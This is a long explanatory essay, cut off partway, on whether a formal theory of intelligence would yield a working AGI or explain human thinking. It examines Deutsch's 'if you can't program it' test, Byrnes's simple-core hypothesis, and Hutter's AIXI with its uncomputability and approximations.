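# Would a formal theory of intelligence give us a working AGI, and what would a theory of learning explain about humans?

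## The argument and the kinds of theory it could mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and perform about as wide a range of intellectual tasks as a person can. Researchers have pursued it since the 1950s, and many of them have also wanted to learn how human minds work. *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*, in Scientific American, describes the dream of artificial intelligence as a way people might understand themselves.

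It is tempting to think that both projects wait on a single discovery. Physics has equations for motion and for electromagnetism. Perhaps learning and reasoning have equations too, and once somebody writes them down, engineers could build the machine and psychologists could explain the person. An argument that nobody has found them yet goes like this:

1. If people knew the equations of general intelligence, they would already have built a working AGI.
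2. If people knew those equations, they would also understand human thinking well.
3. Nobody has built a working AGI.
4. Nobody understands human thinking well.
5. So nobody knows the equations of general intelligence.

The argument's form is valid, so the conclusion must be true if the premises are. It is the same form as "if it had rained, the street would be wet; the street is dry; so it hasn't rained". The argument uses it twice, once for machines and once for people, and either route would be enough alone. Someone who thinks the equations have already been written down therefore has to rebut both. Each route works only if its premises are true and "the equations of general intelligence" means the same thing each time it occurs.

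No single text seems to set out the whole argument, though parts of it are easy to find. The physicist David Deutsch comes closest. *If you can't program it, you haven't understood it* (2024) reproduces two passages from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. In one, he offers the page's title as a test of any claim to have explained a computational task. In the other, he writes that once philosophers solve the problem of how creativity works, "programming it will not be difficult". That is premise 1, with creativity in place of general intelligence. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School website, he also claims both that no brain on Earth is close to knowing what brains do and that the AGI field has made no progress in six decades. He wrote this before large language models, the text-predicting programs behind today's chatbots.

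Premise 2 is harder to find in print. Scientific American describes the hope that we would learn about ourselves from the machine, whereas in premise 2 that knowledge would come from the equations.

Premise 3 depends on what counts as an AGI, and in 2026 people dispute whether some existing system already qualifies. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* reports that academics have no consensus on what would qualify. Deutsch doubts that a test could settle the dispute, because he thinks nobody can test for AGI as they would test a piece of software (The Decoder, *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*).

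Premise 1 says "already", so it also assumes that only knowledge is missing, meaning that computers are fast enough and somebody has had time to use them. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), founders of the field, granted in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* that the machines of the day might be too slow and too small to simulate many higher functions of the brain, but they named the inability to write good enough programs as the major obstacle. Half a century later, McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, still thought that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He noted that some people thought AI needed much faster computers as well as new ideas. If they are right, somebody could know the equations and still be unable to build the machine.

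### Enough for the machine, or needed for it

Premise 1 is that a formal theory of intelligence is sufficient for a working AGI. People often confuse this with the converse claim, that such a theory is necessary.

Knowledge that is sufficient for a task may not be necessary, and vice versa. Knowing the combination is enough to open a bicycle lock with three dials of ten digits each, but a thief can also open it by trying all 1,000 settings. A safe that is too strong to drill might require both a twenty-digit combination and a key. A thief would need to know the combination, because trying every setting at one a second would take about three trillion years, but could not open the safe without the key.

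Both claims have defenders. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that discusses Deutsch's ideas, states the necessity claim: people cannot program the human ability to create explanations until they understand how it works, and making present systems larger will not produce it. Deutsch appears to hold both claims, since he blames the lack of progress on a lack of understanding and expects the programming to be easy once people have that understanding.

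Others deny that builders need to understand intelligence. In a short LessWrong forum thread, *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a commenter quotes the maxim that progress requires truly understanding what you are trying to make, and answers "No you don't", arguing that machine learning routinely produces working algorithms that nobody understands. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI when they don't even understand intelligence?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes the same argument. The page's examples are gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's weights in small steps to reduce its error and which people can run without understanding intelligence, and natural selection, which produced human intelligence with no understanding at all.

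The example of evolution seems to refute the claim that intelligence cannot arise without a theory of it. It doesn't show that engineers can build intelligence by trial and error with the resources they have, and the website says that understanding may or may not help in practice. Nor does the example refute premise 1, just as a thief who opens a bicycle lock by trying every setting hasn't shown that the combination would have failed. If a company built an AGI next year purely by trial and error, premise 3 would be false and the argument from machines would fail, but its conclusion, that nobody knows the equations, could still be true.

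### Some terms

The equations would mostly describe learning, which here means a lasting change in a system, caused by data, that improves its later predictions or actions. A learner also needs a prior, which is the weight it gives to each hypothesis before it sees any data.

Suppose a learner thinks a coin has a 1 percent chance of having two heads and a 99 percent chance of being fair. Ten tosses all come up heads. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating, multiplies each starting probability by the chance of ten heads under that hypothesis (certainty for the two-headed coin, 1 in 1,024 for the fair one), then rescales the results to add up to one. The learner now gives the two-headed coin a probability of about 91 percent. Another learner, who started at one in a million, ends at about 0.1 percent. Both saw the same tosses and neither made a mistake. They differ only because of their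 priors, the probabilities they started with, so a theory of learning that doesn't specify the prior leaves much of what a learner will conclude undetermined.

A quantity is uncomputable if no program can calculate it, however much time and memory the program has. As an example, McCarthy mentions that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation in several variables, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. A problem is intractable if a program could solve it, but the time or memory required grows too fast for any real machine. Finding the combination of the safe becomes intractable as dials are added, because each one multiplies the work by ten.

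### Three theories of chess

"The equations of general intelligence" could mean at least three things. Chess is a good example for telling them apart because one kind of theory of chess is complete.

Call a finished game −1 if the player whose turn it is stands in checkmate, and 0 if it is a draw. The value V of any unfinished position p, for the player about to move, is then

V(p) = the largest value of −V(q), where q runs over the positions that one legal move can reach.

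The minus sign is there because whatever is good for the opponent is bad for the player. Applying the formula backwards from every possible ending gives the value of every position, and therefore the perfect moves. The search would finish, because the rules on draws can stop a game from running on for ever. This is a theory of the ideal, since it specifies perfect choice however much computing that takes.

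It also doesn't provide a program that can play. If each position offered thirty legal moves and a game lasted forty moves a side, there would be about 10^118 possible games. McCarthy put the speed needed to beat a world champion at 200 million positions a second. At that speed, the search would take about 10^110 seconds, even counting only one position per game. The 1955 Dartmouth proposal describes the same difficulty for any problem where a machine can check an answer mechanically. One way to solve such a problem is to try all possible answers in order. The proposal calls this method inefficient and says that ruling it out would take a theory of how complex different calculations are.

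Real chess programs look a limited number of moves ahead, use estimates where the formula would use final results, and concentrate on promising lines. They still use the formula, but it doesn't show which estimates to trust or which lines to skip. A theory that explained how to make those choices would be a theory of design, which an engineer could use to work out what to build to get the desired performance with limited time, memory and data.

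A theory of the mechanism describes how a particular system, such as a grandmaster's brain or a trained neural network, actually learns or chooses. McCarthy complained that chess programs had reached grandmaster level by substituting computation for understanding. He thought people divide a position into parts, analyse the parts separately and then work out how they interact, while the programs he knew analysed the position as a whole.

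The original argument leads to a false conclusion when applied to chess. By the same reasoning, if people knew the equations of chess, they would have built a perfect player, and since nobody has built one, nobody knows the equations. But the equation is printed above. The argument fails because it assumes that a theory of the ideal is enough to build a machine. Its premise about people fails too, because nobody has learned how grandmasters think from the formula for perfect play, or from building a program that could beat them.

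Chess is a favorable case for the theory of the ideal, because the rules list everything that matters. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, written in the late 1990s, McCarthy pointed out that formal theories in physics share this advantage, because scientists decide beforehand which phenomena to include. Problems in ordinary life come with no such list. His example is an exam question that asks how to find the height of a building using a barometer. A student could measure the air pressure at the top and the bottom, drop the barometer and time its fall, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the height. Nobody could write out in advance all the common knowledge that might be relevant to grading the answers.

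### What happens to the premises

Premise 1 is therefore weak if we read it as a claim about perfect intelligence. It might still hold if approximating perfect intelligence took little computation, but that claim would need its own evidence.

The argument is more plausible as a claim about the mechanism of the human mind. McCarthy wrote that if we understood enough about how the human intellect works, we could simulate it. This depends heavily on what counts as "enough". Someone might know the exact rule by which brain cells adjust their connections and still lack the wiring a child is born with, or the years of experience that follow.

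If premise 1 is a claim about design, it is nearly true by definition, and only a lack of money, hardware or time could make it fail. McCarthy's other route to human-level AI is close to this reading. He argued that people can write intelligent programs to the extent that they understand the problems anyone with goals faces in the world. He expected both routes to succeed eventually and called it a race, though in 2007 he wrote that "both racers seem to be walking".

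Premise 2, by contrast, is immediately true if the theory is a full theory of the human mechanism. A theory of the ideal might show only how far people fall short of perfection, and a theory of design might describe a machine that works quite unlike a person. The argument therefore risks switching from one kind of theory to another between its premises, since a theory of design makes premise 1 look obvious and a theory of the human mechanism does the same for premise 2. If the premises are supported in this way, they lead to two separate conclusions, that nobody has a recipe for an AGI and that nobody has a full account of the human mind. Neither conclusion rules out that a theory of the ideal is already known.

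In the LessWrong post *Artificial general intelligence is here and it's useless*, the author doubted that a definition of intelligence exists. A commenter offered AIXI, Marcus Hutter's equation for an ideal agent, as one. The author answered that a definition doesn't count if nobody can use it to get an intelligent agent. He called AIXI an empty formalism and pointed to the physical limits on computing. The commenter conceded that AIXI is uncomputable and that the crude approximations programmers had built were a poor path to AGI, but thought the same objection would also rule out integrals, which would take infinitely many steps to sum exactly and which engineers approximate every day.

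The comparison with integrals correctly shows that an unreachable ideal can still guide practical work. But engineers know how to approximate an integral with little computation and how large their error will be, and that knowledge is a theory of design. The commenter had no equivalent for AIXI. The author's standard has a different problem. If a theory counts only when it yields an agent, premise 1 is true by definition, and the argument shows little more than that nobody has built such an agent. McCarthy's view was closer to the author's. He knew the mathematics of shortest programs on which AIXI draws and called it relevant. Yet when asked for a solid definition of intelligence that doesn't depend on human intelligence, he answered "Not yet", because nobody could characterise in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent.

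People who disagree about the argument may therefore be disagreeing about any of these questions:

- Does a formal theory of general intelligence already exist? The commenter's case for AIXI is a case that it does, at least for the ideal.
- If it doesn't, can one exist? Intelligence might have a compact description, as momentum does, or it might be a patchwork of mechanisms with no short summary.
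- Would the theory yield a machine? This turns on whether it covers design, and on how much computing the design would need.
- Would it describe people? A theory could be correct about thinking in general, and even run on a computer, while missing most of what goes on in a human head.

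## The view that whoever understands intelligence can program it

David Deutsch is the clearest defender of premise 1, and he answers all four questions. He thinks that nobody has a theory of general intelligence yet, but that one can be found. In his view, this theory would let programmers build an AGI and would also describe people, because general intelligence is what makes somebody a person.

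Deutsch's test comes in two wordings. One is "if you can't program it, you haven't understood it". *My opinion about theories of consciousness, creativity or artificial general intelligence* has "If you haven't programmed it" instead, and applies the test to consciousness and any other computational task. This second wording is much stricter, because someone who had worked out how creativity works would still fail until they had finished writing the code. The wording with "can't" is easier to defend, so this section uses it.

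### Why a program must exist

In his 2012 Oxford Martin School essay, Deutsch starts from the universality of computation. Given enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer can run a program that emulates, to any desired precision, whatever the laws of physics make a physical object do. A brain is a physical object, so some program would emulate a brain, including its thinking, and AGI must therefore be possible.

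The philosopher John Searle objected that the computer is just another metaphor for the mind, like the steam engine and later the telegraph system. Deutsch answers that the universality of computation follows from the known laws of physics, so it is not a metaphor. Others have suggested that brains use quantum computation, which would explain why ordinary computers haven't matched them. Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, finds this implausible.

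If Deutsch is right, a suitable program exists, but his argument doesn't show which program it is or limit how long it would take to run. The argument also implies that a laboratory could create an AGI by scanning a brain in enough detail and emulating it, and the staff might have no idea how it thinks. Programming an AGI therefore doesn't prove that someone understands intelligence, though Deutsch needs only the claim that failing to program one proves a lack of understanding.

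### Conjecture and criticism

Deutsch thinks that finding the program is a job for philosophy rather than computer science or the study of the brain. He holds that the ability to create new explanations sets people apart, and that nobody can explain this ability in enough detail to program it.

The part he thinks we do know comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper. In Popper's account, people run into a problem, guess at an explanation, and then try to find out what is wrong with it. The editor's introduction to Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) describes theories as bold conjectures that evidence tests but does not produce. Popper thought that induction, the traditional view in which people derive general theories from observing many cases, never happens.

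Deutsch uses the calendar as an example. He saw years that began with 19 thousands of times, without exception, until one day they began with 20. He wasn't surprised, because he knew why the digits were there. A learner that merely extended the pattern would have predicted another year beginning with 19.

Critics reply that this is a problem only for a very naive learner. One that had also watched other counters roll over would have learned from data to expect 2000 after 1999. This seems right, but it doesn't answer another version of Deutsch's complaint. The earlier learner, who thought a coin was either fair or two-headed, used Bayes' theorem to move probability between those two hypotheses. If a trick machine had been tossing a fair coin so that it always landed heads up, no number of tosses would have added that explanation to the list. Updating needs a list of hypotheses, and Deutsch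 wants to know where new ones come from. One answer, the idea behind AIXI, is to start with every hypothesis that a program could express, but then nobody can compute the result.

Deutsch gives another reason why ordinary programming methods fail. If you want a program that converts temperatures, you can write down the right output for each input. You can't do the same for a program meant to explain dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity helps hold galaxies together, because listing the acceptable explanations would mean making the discovery yourself and leaving the program nothing to create. In *Creative blocks*, the full version of the 2012 essay, he concludes that nobody can specify what distinguishes human brains the way they specify other attributes of programs.

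A program could check an answer without already having it. It could generate hypotheses at random, work out what each one implies, and discard those that clash with the telescope data. But it would have an enormous number of hypotheses to try, and plenty of silly theories would fit the data too. The program would need some way to reach sensible guesses quickly and to recognise a good explanation. Some of Deutsch's critics call that an engineering problem about search, while he calls it philosophy, though the label may not matter much.

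He also thinks prediction is the wrong target. He says only a tiny part of thinking is about predicting anything, and that people also think about right and wrong, about fiction, and about thinking itself. The Decoder quotes him saying that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations rather than mechanically turning them into actions. In the 2012 essay, he compares the idea of an AGI that translates experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas with the idea of treating infections by balancing the bodily humours.

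This is the weakest part of his case. Training a system to predict might produce thought even if people spend little of their time predicting. Natural selection favors only traits that help organisms survive and reproduce, but it still produced humans, who can do physics.

Deutsch nonetheless expects the answer to be short. Citing Richard Byrne's research on gorillas, he says that apes copy useful behaviours without understanding what they are for. He argues that if humans can create explanations and apes can't, the information for this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He therefore finds it plausible that "just a single idea" stands in the way of AGI.

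One reader of the essay pointed out a gap in this argument. If intelligence takes four ingredients and chimpanzees already have three, the difference in DNA measures only the fourth. Programmers have to supply all four, and in 2012 nobody could program even a chimpanzee's intelligence.

### Checking the test

Failure to program something shows a failure to understand it only if understanding always leads to a program. Written out, the route looks like this:

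1. Somebody understands how a task gets done.
2. Their theory is constructive, meaning that it gives them a procedure and doesn't merely show that one exists.
3. Machines can run the procedure at a cost people can pay.
4. Somebody has had time to write the program.
5. So a working program exists.

The board game Hex shows how a theory can fail to be constructive. Two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect their own two sides of the board, and no game can end in a draw. John Nash proved that the first player can always win. Suppose the second player had a method that always won. The first player could put a stone anywhere and then use that method as if they were the second player, since an extra stone never hurts. Both players would then be sure to win, which is impossible. The proof doesn't help the first player choose a move. Deutsch's argument from universality is also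 non-constructive.

He could answer that we understand *that* the first player can win but not *how*. That's fair, but then "understanding" a task means having a constructive theory of it, which makes step 2 true by definition.

The formula for perfect chess specifies a procedure, but running it would take too much computation. If typing the formula into a computer counts as programming perfect chess, then Deutsch's test is about writing programs, and it can't by itself support premise 1, which is about a working machine. If it doesn't count, a person can know exactly what procedure to follow and still fail the test because the hardware is too slow.

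The time between understanding something and building it matters for premise 1, because in some technologies the equations came decades before the device. It matters less for the wording with "can't".

Deutsch wrote in 2012 that nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing, the pioneer of computing, would have been. By then researchers had been trying for six decades, so lack of time is a poor explanation for the failure. Slow hardware is a better one, and Deutsch's universality argument can't rule it out, because it allows the computer as much time as it needs. So he has decent evidence that nobody in 2012 had a constructive theory that took little computing power to run. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has made a similar but more cautious claim, that true understanding might lead directly to an AGI design.

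### Natural selection as a test case

Evolution is a good test case because biologists agree that the theory is sound. Organisms vary, their offspring inherit the variations, and variants that leave more offspring become more common. Programmers have used the same ingredients to write evolutionary algorithms. Such a program might start with a population of antenna designs, score each one, copy the best with small random changes, and repeat. This can produce very good antennas, but nothing else. On Earth, evolution produced cells with nuclei, then eyes, then brains. Researchers call a process that keeps producing new kinds of things in this way open-ended evolution.

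A speaker in *If you can't program it, you haven't understood it*, a conversation about Deutsch's ideas, applies the title's test to evolution. He argues that evolutionary algorithms don't count as programming natural selection because they don't produce artificial creatures that evolve towards increasing complexity under pressure from an environment. He takes this as a sign of how much we still don't know about evolution.

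This view has some merit. The programs contain every ingredient in the textbook summary and still stall, so perhaps the summary leaves something out. For example, it doesn't specify what kind of environment keeps producing new problems, or what kind of genetic code lets small changes have useful effects.

But perhaps the test is too strict. The theory of natural selection explains why living things look designed, and evidence from fossils, breeding and genetics supports it. A disappointing result in computing seems a poor reason to say that biologists don't understand it. The programs may also be too small. Roughly 10^30 microbes are alive on Earth at any moment, and life has had more than three billion years to evolve. A simulation with a million creatures and a million generations has 10^12 creatures in total, a billionth of a billionth of the number alive now.

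Much bigger simulations would help to settle this. If the same algorithms kept producing new adaptations, the theory was fine and the computers were too small. If they stalled as before, the theory is probably missing something. Nobody can run a simulation on the scale of a planet, so the question is open. From the evidence, I think the theory explains where adaptations come from but not how to set up a world that never stops producing new ones. Whether someone who can explain only the first understands evolution depends partly on what we mean by "understand".

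The example is especially awkward for Deutsch because Popper's account of thinking has the same structure as natural selection, with guesses in place of mutations and criticism in place of selection. A program that guesses and checks is easy to write, but we have no reason to expect it to do better than evolutionary algorithms. Deutsch seems to accept this, since he writes that clearing away the misconceptions will not by itself provide the answer. A theory of intelligence could therefore be true and as well supported as natural selection is now without enabling engineers to build an AGI. Anyone who counts such a theory as "the equations of general intelligence" should reject premise 1.

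### A simple core in the brain

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, argued in 2025 for a view close to Deutsch's, but from biology. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that brains have and large language models lack.

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He thinks it is more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts from random connections. The design for the whole brain has to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes, which also has to specify the rest of the body. Yet with this one design, unmodified, humans invented farming, science and rockets, none of which had any straightforward connection to life on the African savannah.

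Nobody knows how the cortex works, and researchers have proposed dozens of conflicting theories about its layers. Byrnes applies a test much like Deutsch's. If one of these theories were correct and complete, he argues, people could turn it into a simulation that did everything the cortex does. The existing simulations are toys, so none of the theories passes. Unlike Deutsch, he expects people who study learning algorithms to find the answer.

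After that, Byrnes expects progress to be fast. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch. Going from the first impressive results to a system far better than people might take up to thirty person-years of work, spread over at most about two years. (He puts the arrival of the new method "probably 5 to 25 years" away.) One reason he expects fast progress is that neuroscientists have already published about 100,000 papers on details of the brain, which engineers could search for any remaining tricks once they understood the outline. Another is that a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did, rather than start by imitating human writing. Byrnes thinks a system able to reach human level this way would surpass it with little extra work.

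One objection is that somebody would already have found such a powerful method if it existed. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom appear many years later than they could have, but he says it does happen, and one of his examples is wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture that had resisted proof despite a million-dollar prize, but whose proof might still turn out to be elegant.

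Several readers doubted that the brain is simple. One thought it incoherent to cite brains as evidence for something simpler than a language model, since brains are messier. Another suspected that parts of the algorithm lie outside the genes, in the machinery that builds the brain. Byrnes's point about the genome limits how long the recipe can be, but only loosely. Three billion letters of DNA, at two bits each, come to about 750 megabytes. Even if only a small share of that concerns the brain, that share could hold a complicated program. A short program can also be hard to find.

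Other readers suspected that AI researchers already know most of what they need. One noted that several network designs perform about as well as the transformer, the design behind most language models, and concluded that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from size. Another replied that the whole approach might have that bottleneck, in which case Byrnes's new approach could still do better. Byrnes predicted that language models would never reach AGI. He didn't argue for this in the essay, but said we would probably find out quite soon.

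Byrnes's hardware estimate is the hardest part to accept. A brain has about 100 trillion connections. If a model needs one byte for each, it takes up 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming card. Byrnes relies on his own opinions about what the brain computes, and readers who don't share them have little reason to believe his estimate.

Premise 1 doesn't need hardware that cheap, though. Another reader estimated that a training run using roughly as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025. If that is roughly right, the price of computing wouldn't stop somebody who knew the brain's algorithm and could run it about as efficiently as the brain does. This helps with the weakest step in Deutsch's inference. Universality shows only that some program could think, given unlimited time, whereas the brain thinks in real time on about 20 watts.

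### Deutsch since the arrival of chatbots

Language models haven't changed Deutsch's mind. In a December 2025 interview, The Spectator Australia's *David Deutsch*, he says that the AI community is nowhere near AGI and that existing language models are not the way to get there. He grants that they can seem human, but says that pets can too, to people who anthropomorphise them.

Deutsch has, however, agreed to something that would count as success. In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, figured out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would make gravity fit with quantum physics. Altman asked whether GPT-8 would be AGI if it could also tell the story of how it did this and why it chose the problem, even if the result still looked like a language model's output. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI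 if…* quotes the question. Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

The story matters to Deutsch because he thinks we know that people are general intelligences from their history of choosing what to care about. Windows Central objects that a machine could solve quantum gravity without mastering a wide range of subjects. This probably wouldn't trouble Deutsch, who thinks the ability to create explanations is what makes something a general intelligence.

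Deutsch's answer implies that he would be wrong that the philosophy has to come first if OpenAI got to GPT-8 by enlarging and refining language models, without anyone having worked out how people create explanations. He could still dispute the result, because a language model can write a story about why it chose a problem whether or not the story is true, and it's hard to see how anyone could tell from the text alone. Almost no human could meet his standard either, so a machine might fall far short of it and still be an AGI by his own definition.

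Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a model could rediscover relativity given only the evidence available to Einstein. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science*, calls this the Einstein test. Albergotti's answer for the models of June 2026 is "Probably not." The test would be easier to mark than one on quantum gravity because judges would know the right answer in advance. But they would have to keep a century of later physics out of the training data, whereas quantum gravity has no finished answer to leak.

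No machine could refute the programming test. GPT-8 wouldn't, because its makers would have built something without claiming to understand it. A counterexample would have to be a person who understood intelligence but couldn't program it, and Deutsch would take the inability as proof that the person didn't understand it. The speaker who discussed evolution reasoned in a similar way. Because nobody had managed to program natural selection, he concluded that we don't fully understand it, even though the theory is well established.

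## The view that a formal theory already exists: AIXI

Deutsch thinks nobody has a theory of general intelligence. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, has argued since 2000 that his one-line equation, AIXI, is such a theory. *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025), a paper about a version of the programming language Lisp, calls it "the only formal description of artificial general intelligence that exists".

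If that is right, premise 1 is hard to defend, because the equation was published a quarter of a century ago and nobody has built an AGI by running it. Anyone who wants to keep the premise has to explain why AIXI doesn't count as the equations of general intelligence.

### Predicting with every program

AIXI builds on a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. His learner could discover even the trick tossing machine, because its list of hypotheses includes every one that can be written as a program.

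Write the data so far as a string of bits, x, and choose a universal machine U, which is a computer that can run any program. The definition in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* is then

M(x) = Σ(p : U(p) begins with x) 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. If you chose each bit of a program by tossing a fair coin, you would produce a particular ten-bit program with probability 2^(−10), or 1/1,024. So M(x) is the probability that a program written this way would print output beginning with x. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x).

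Suppose only two programs still fit the data. One is 50 bits long and predicts that the next bit is 1, while the other is 60 bits long and predicts 0. The shorter program gets 2^10 = 1,024 times as much weight, so the learner assigns 1 a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9 percent. If the next bit is 0, the learner rules out the shorter program and uses only the longer one.

The reason this works is simple when the data contain no randomness. Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates them. That program alone contributes 2^(−1,000) to M(x), however long x gets. Each time the learner gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less, M(x) at least halves. It can't halve more than 1,000 times without falling below 2^(−1,000), so the learner makes at most 1,000 such mistakes.

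Solomonoff proved a similar result for random data. Let μ stand for the true probabilities and K(μ) for the length of the shortest program that computes them. At each step, take the gap between the learner's probability for the next bit and the true one, and square it. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives the limit on the expected total of these squares, over the whole infinite future, as

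½ · ln 2 · K(μ)

plus a constant. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, this comes to about 347. The learner could be wrong by 0.1 (a squared gap of 0.01) at about 34,700 steps on average, but it couldn't go on making errors of that size for ever. The only assumption about the world is that some program can compute its probabilities. Hutter concludes that the problem of predicting sequences has a universal solution, if we ignore the cost of computing it.

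### From prediction to action

An agent has a harder job than a predictor, because what it sees next depends on what it does. AIXI lives in cycles. In each one it acts, then receives an observation and a reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its rule for choosing an action (the brackets after each max or Σ show what it runs over):

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

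- k is the current cycle and m is the last cycle of the agent's life.
- aₖ is the action in cycle k, such as moving a limb. oₖ is the observation that follows, such as a camera image, and rₖ is the reward, such as +1 for winning a game of chess.
- [rₖ + … + rₘ] is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life.
- q is a program that might be the world. U(q, a₁…aₘ) is what the universal machine outputs when it runs q on the agent's actions. The last sum keeps only the programs that match everything the agent has perceived so far, along with whichever possible future the formula is considering.
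- 2^(−ℓ(q)) is Solomonoff's weight for q.
- Each of the other sums adds up the results for everything the agent might perceive next, and each max picks the action with the highest result. "Arg max" means that the formula returns the best action itself, not its value.

For example, suppose the agent has one cycle left and can press a left or a right button. Two programs still fit its history. One is 20 bits long and gives 1 point for left and nothing for right. The other is 23 bits long and gives nothing for left and 5 points for right. The shorter program gets eight times as much weight, so left scores 8 × 1 = 8, right scores 1 × 5 = 5, and AIXI presses left. If the longer program gave 10 points for right, AIXI would press right, even though that program has less weight.

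The alternation of max and Σ resembles the formula for perfect chess, with an average over possible worlds in place of the opponent. But the chess formula requires the rules of chess, while AIXI doesn't need any rules in advance because it starts with every program and drops the ones that contradict its experience.

Hutter thinks AIXI does more than restate the problem. In 2003 he pointed out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because nobody has defined exactly what problem a driver has to solve. He offers AIXI as that definition.

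Shane Legg and Hutter used the same ingredients in 2007 to define a score for any agent. They took intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In the notation of Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, slightly simplified, the score is

Υ(π) = Σ(ν) w(ν) · V(π, ν)

A policy π is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. The sum runs over all the environments ν that AIXI considers, V(π, ν) is the policy's expected reward in environment ν on a scale from 0 to 1, and w(ν) is the environment's weight. A standard choice for the weight is 2^(−K(ν)), so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. No agent can score exactly 0 or 1, because the sum includes an environment that always gives the maximum reward and one that never gives any. AIXI has the highest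 possible score, and a version of AIXI that tries to minimise its reward has the lowest.

This is the kind of definition that McCarthy said nobody yet had. Whether it's a good one is another matter.

### Why nobody can run it

AIXI is uncomputable. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this by contradiction in *On the Computability of AIXI*. If a program could compute AIXI's actions, a programmer could write a world that contains a copy of that program. This world would give no reward as long as the agent did what AIXI would do, and the maximum reward forever once the agent did anything else.

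AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, so it would come to expect almost nothing from carrying on. But the trap is itself a program, so AIXI gave it some weight at the start, and that weight never falls below its starting value because the trap fits everything AIXI sees. The expected value of doing something else therefore stays above some fixed positive number. Eventually the expected value of carrying on would drop below that number, and AIXI would have to choose a different action from the one it actually chooses. This is a contradiction, so no such program exists.

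A program can approximate some uncomputable quantities by printing a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even though nobody can tell when it has settled. Mathematicians call these quantities limit computable, and they include Solomonoff's predictions. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must also be limit computable if it's going to guide practical research. They then show that AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it for an unlimited future, is not limit computable for at least some choices of universal machine.

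One difficulty is that two actions might have exactly the same value. A program that keeps refining its estimates will eventually find the better of two unequal actions, but if they are equal, its estimates will never rule out a small difference. Another difficulty comes from programs that model the world but stop producing output, as though the world had ended. The original formula counts only the rewards in futures that go on forever, and no finite amount of computing can confirm that a future does. Ignoring futures that end also leads to odd choices. For example, an agent using the original formula would choose a reward of 0.01 followed by an empty world that lasts forever over a reward of 1 followed by the end of the world.

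Leike and Hutter fix both problems by counting rewards in futures that end and by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best. This near-optimal version is limit computable whichever universal machine you choose, and the margin can shrink towards zero as the agent ages.

AIXI still doesn't tell us how to build a working machine. An engineer could leave a computer refining its guess for a century and not know whether the current guess was any good.

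### AIXI on a budget

Hutter proposed a computable version, AIXItl, in which t is the computing time allowed per cycle and l is the maximum program length. It considers every program within these limits that comes with a proof that the program doesn't overestimate its future reward. Each program suggests an action and estimates the reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter shows that, by his own measure, AIXItl is at least as intelligent as any other agent within the same limits.

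AIXItl takes about t × 2^l time per cycle, where t is the time allowed for each program and l is the maximum program length in bits. A limit of 1,000 bits allows programs of 125 characters. Since 2^1,000 is about 1.07 × 10^301, a single decision would take around 10^292 seconds even if each program needed only a billionth of a second. The universe is roughly 4 × 10^17 seconds old. AIXItl also has to search for proofs before its first action. The formula in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* gives about 10^307 steps for a search through proofs of up to 1,000 bits.

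Hutter acknowledged this in 2003, when he wrote that he had "reduced the AI problem to (mere) computational questions", and added that these questions were themselves highly complicated. His example of encryption shows how hard they can be. If AIXI is given a public key and a message encrypted with it, it needs very little data to learn to read the message, because a short program can do so by finding the key's prime factors. That program would take far too long to run, but AIXI's formula doesn't include running time, so breaking a strong code is an easy task under the theory. Hutter considers this separation of data from computing time a key insight, because it made an elegant theory possible.

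Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, built a version that could actually run. They replaced both halves of the formula:

- For learning, they gave up on considering all programs. Their agent predicts each bit from the bits just before it, using a mixture of many small models in which simpler ones count for more. They adapted this method, context tree weighting, from data compression.
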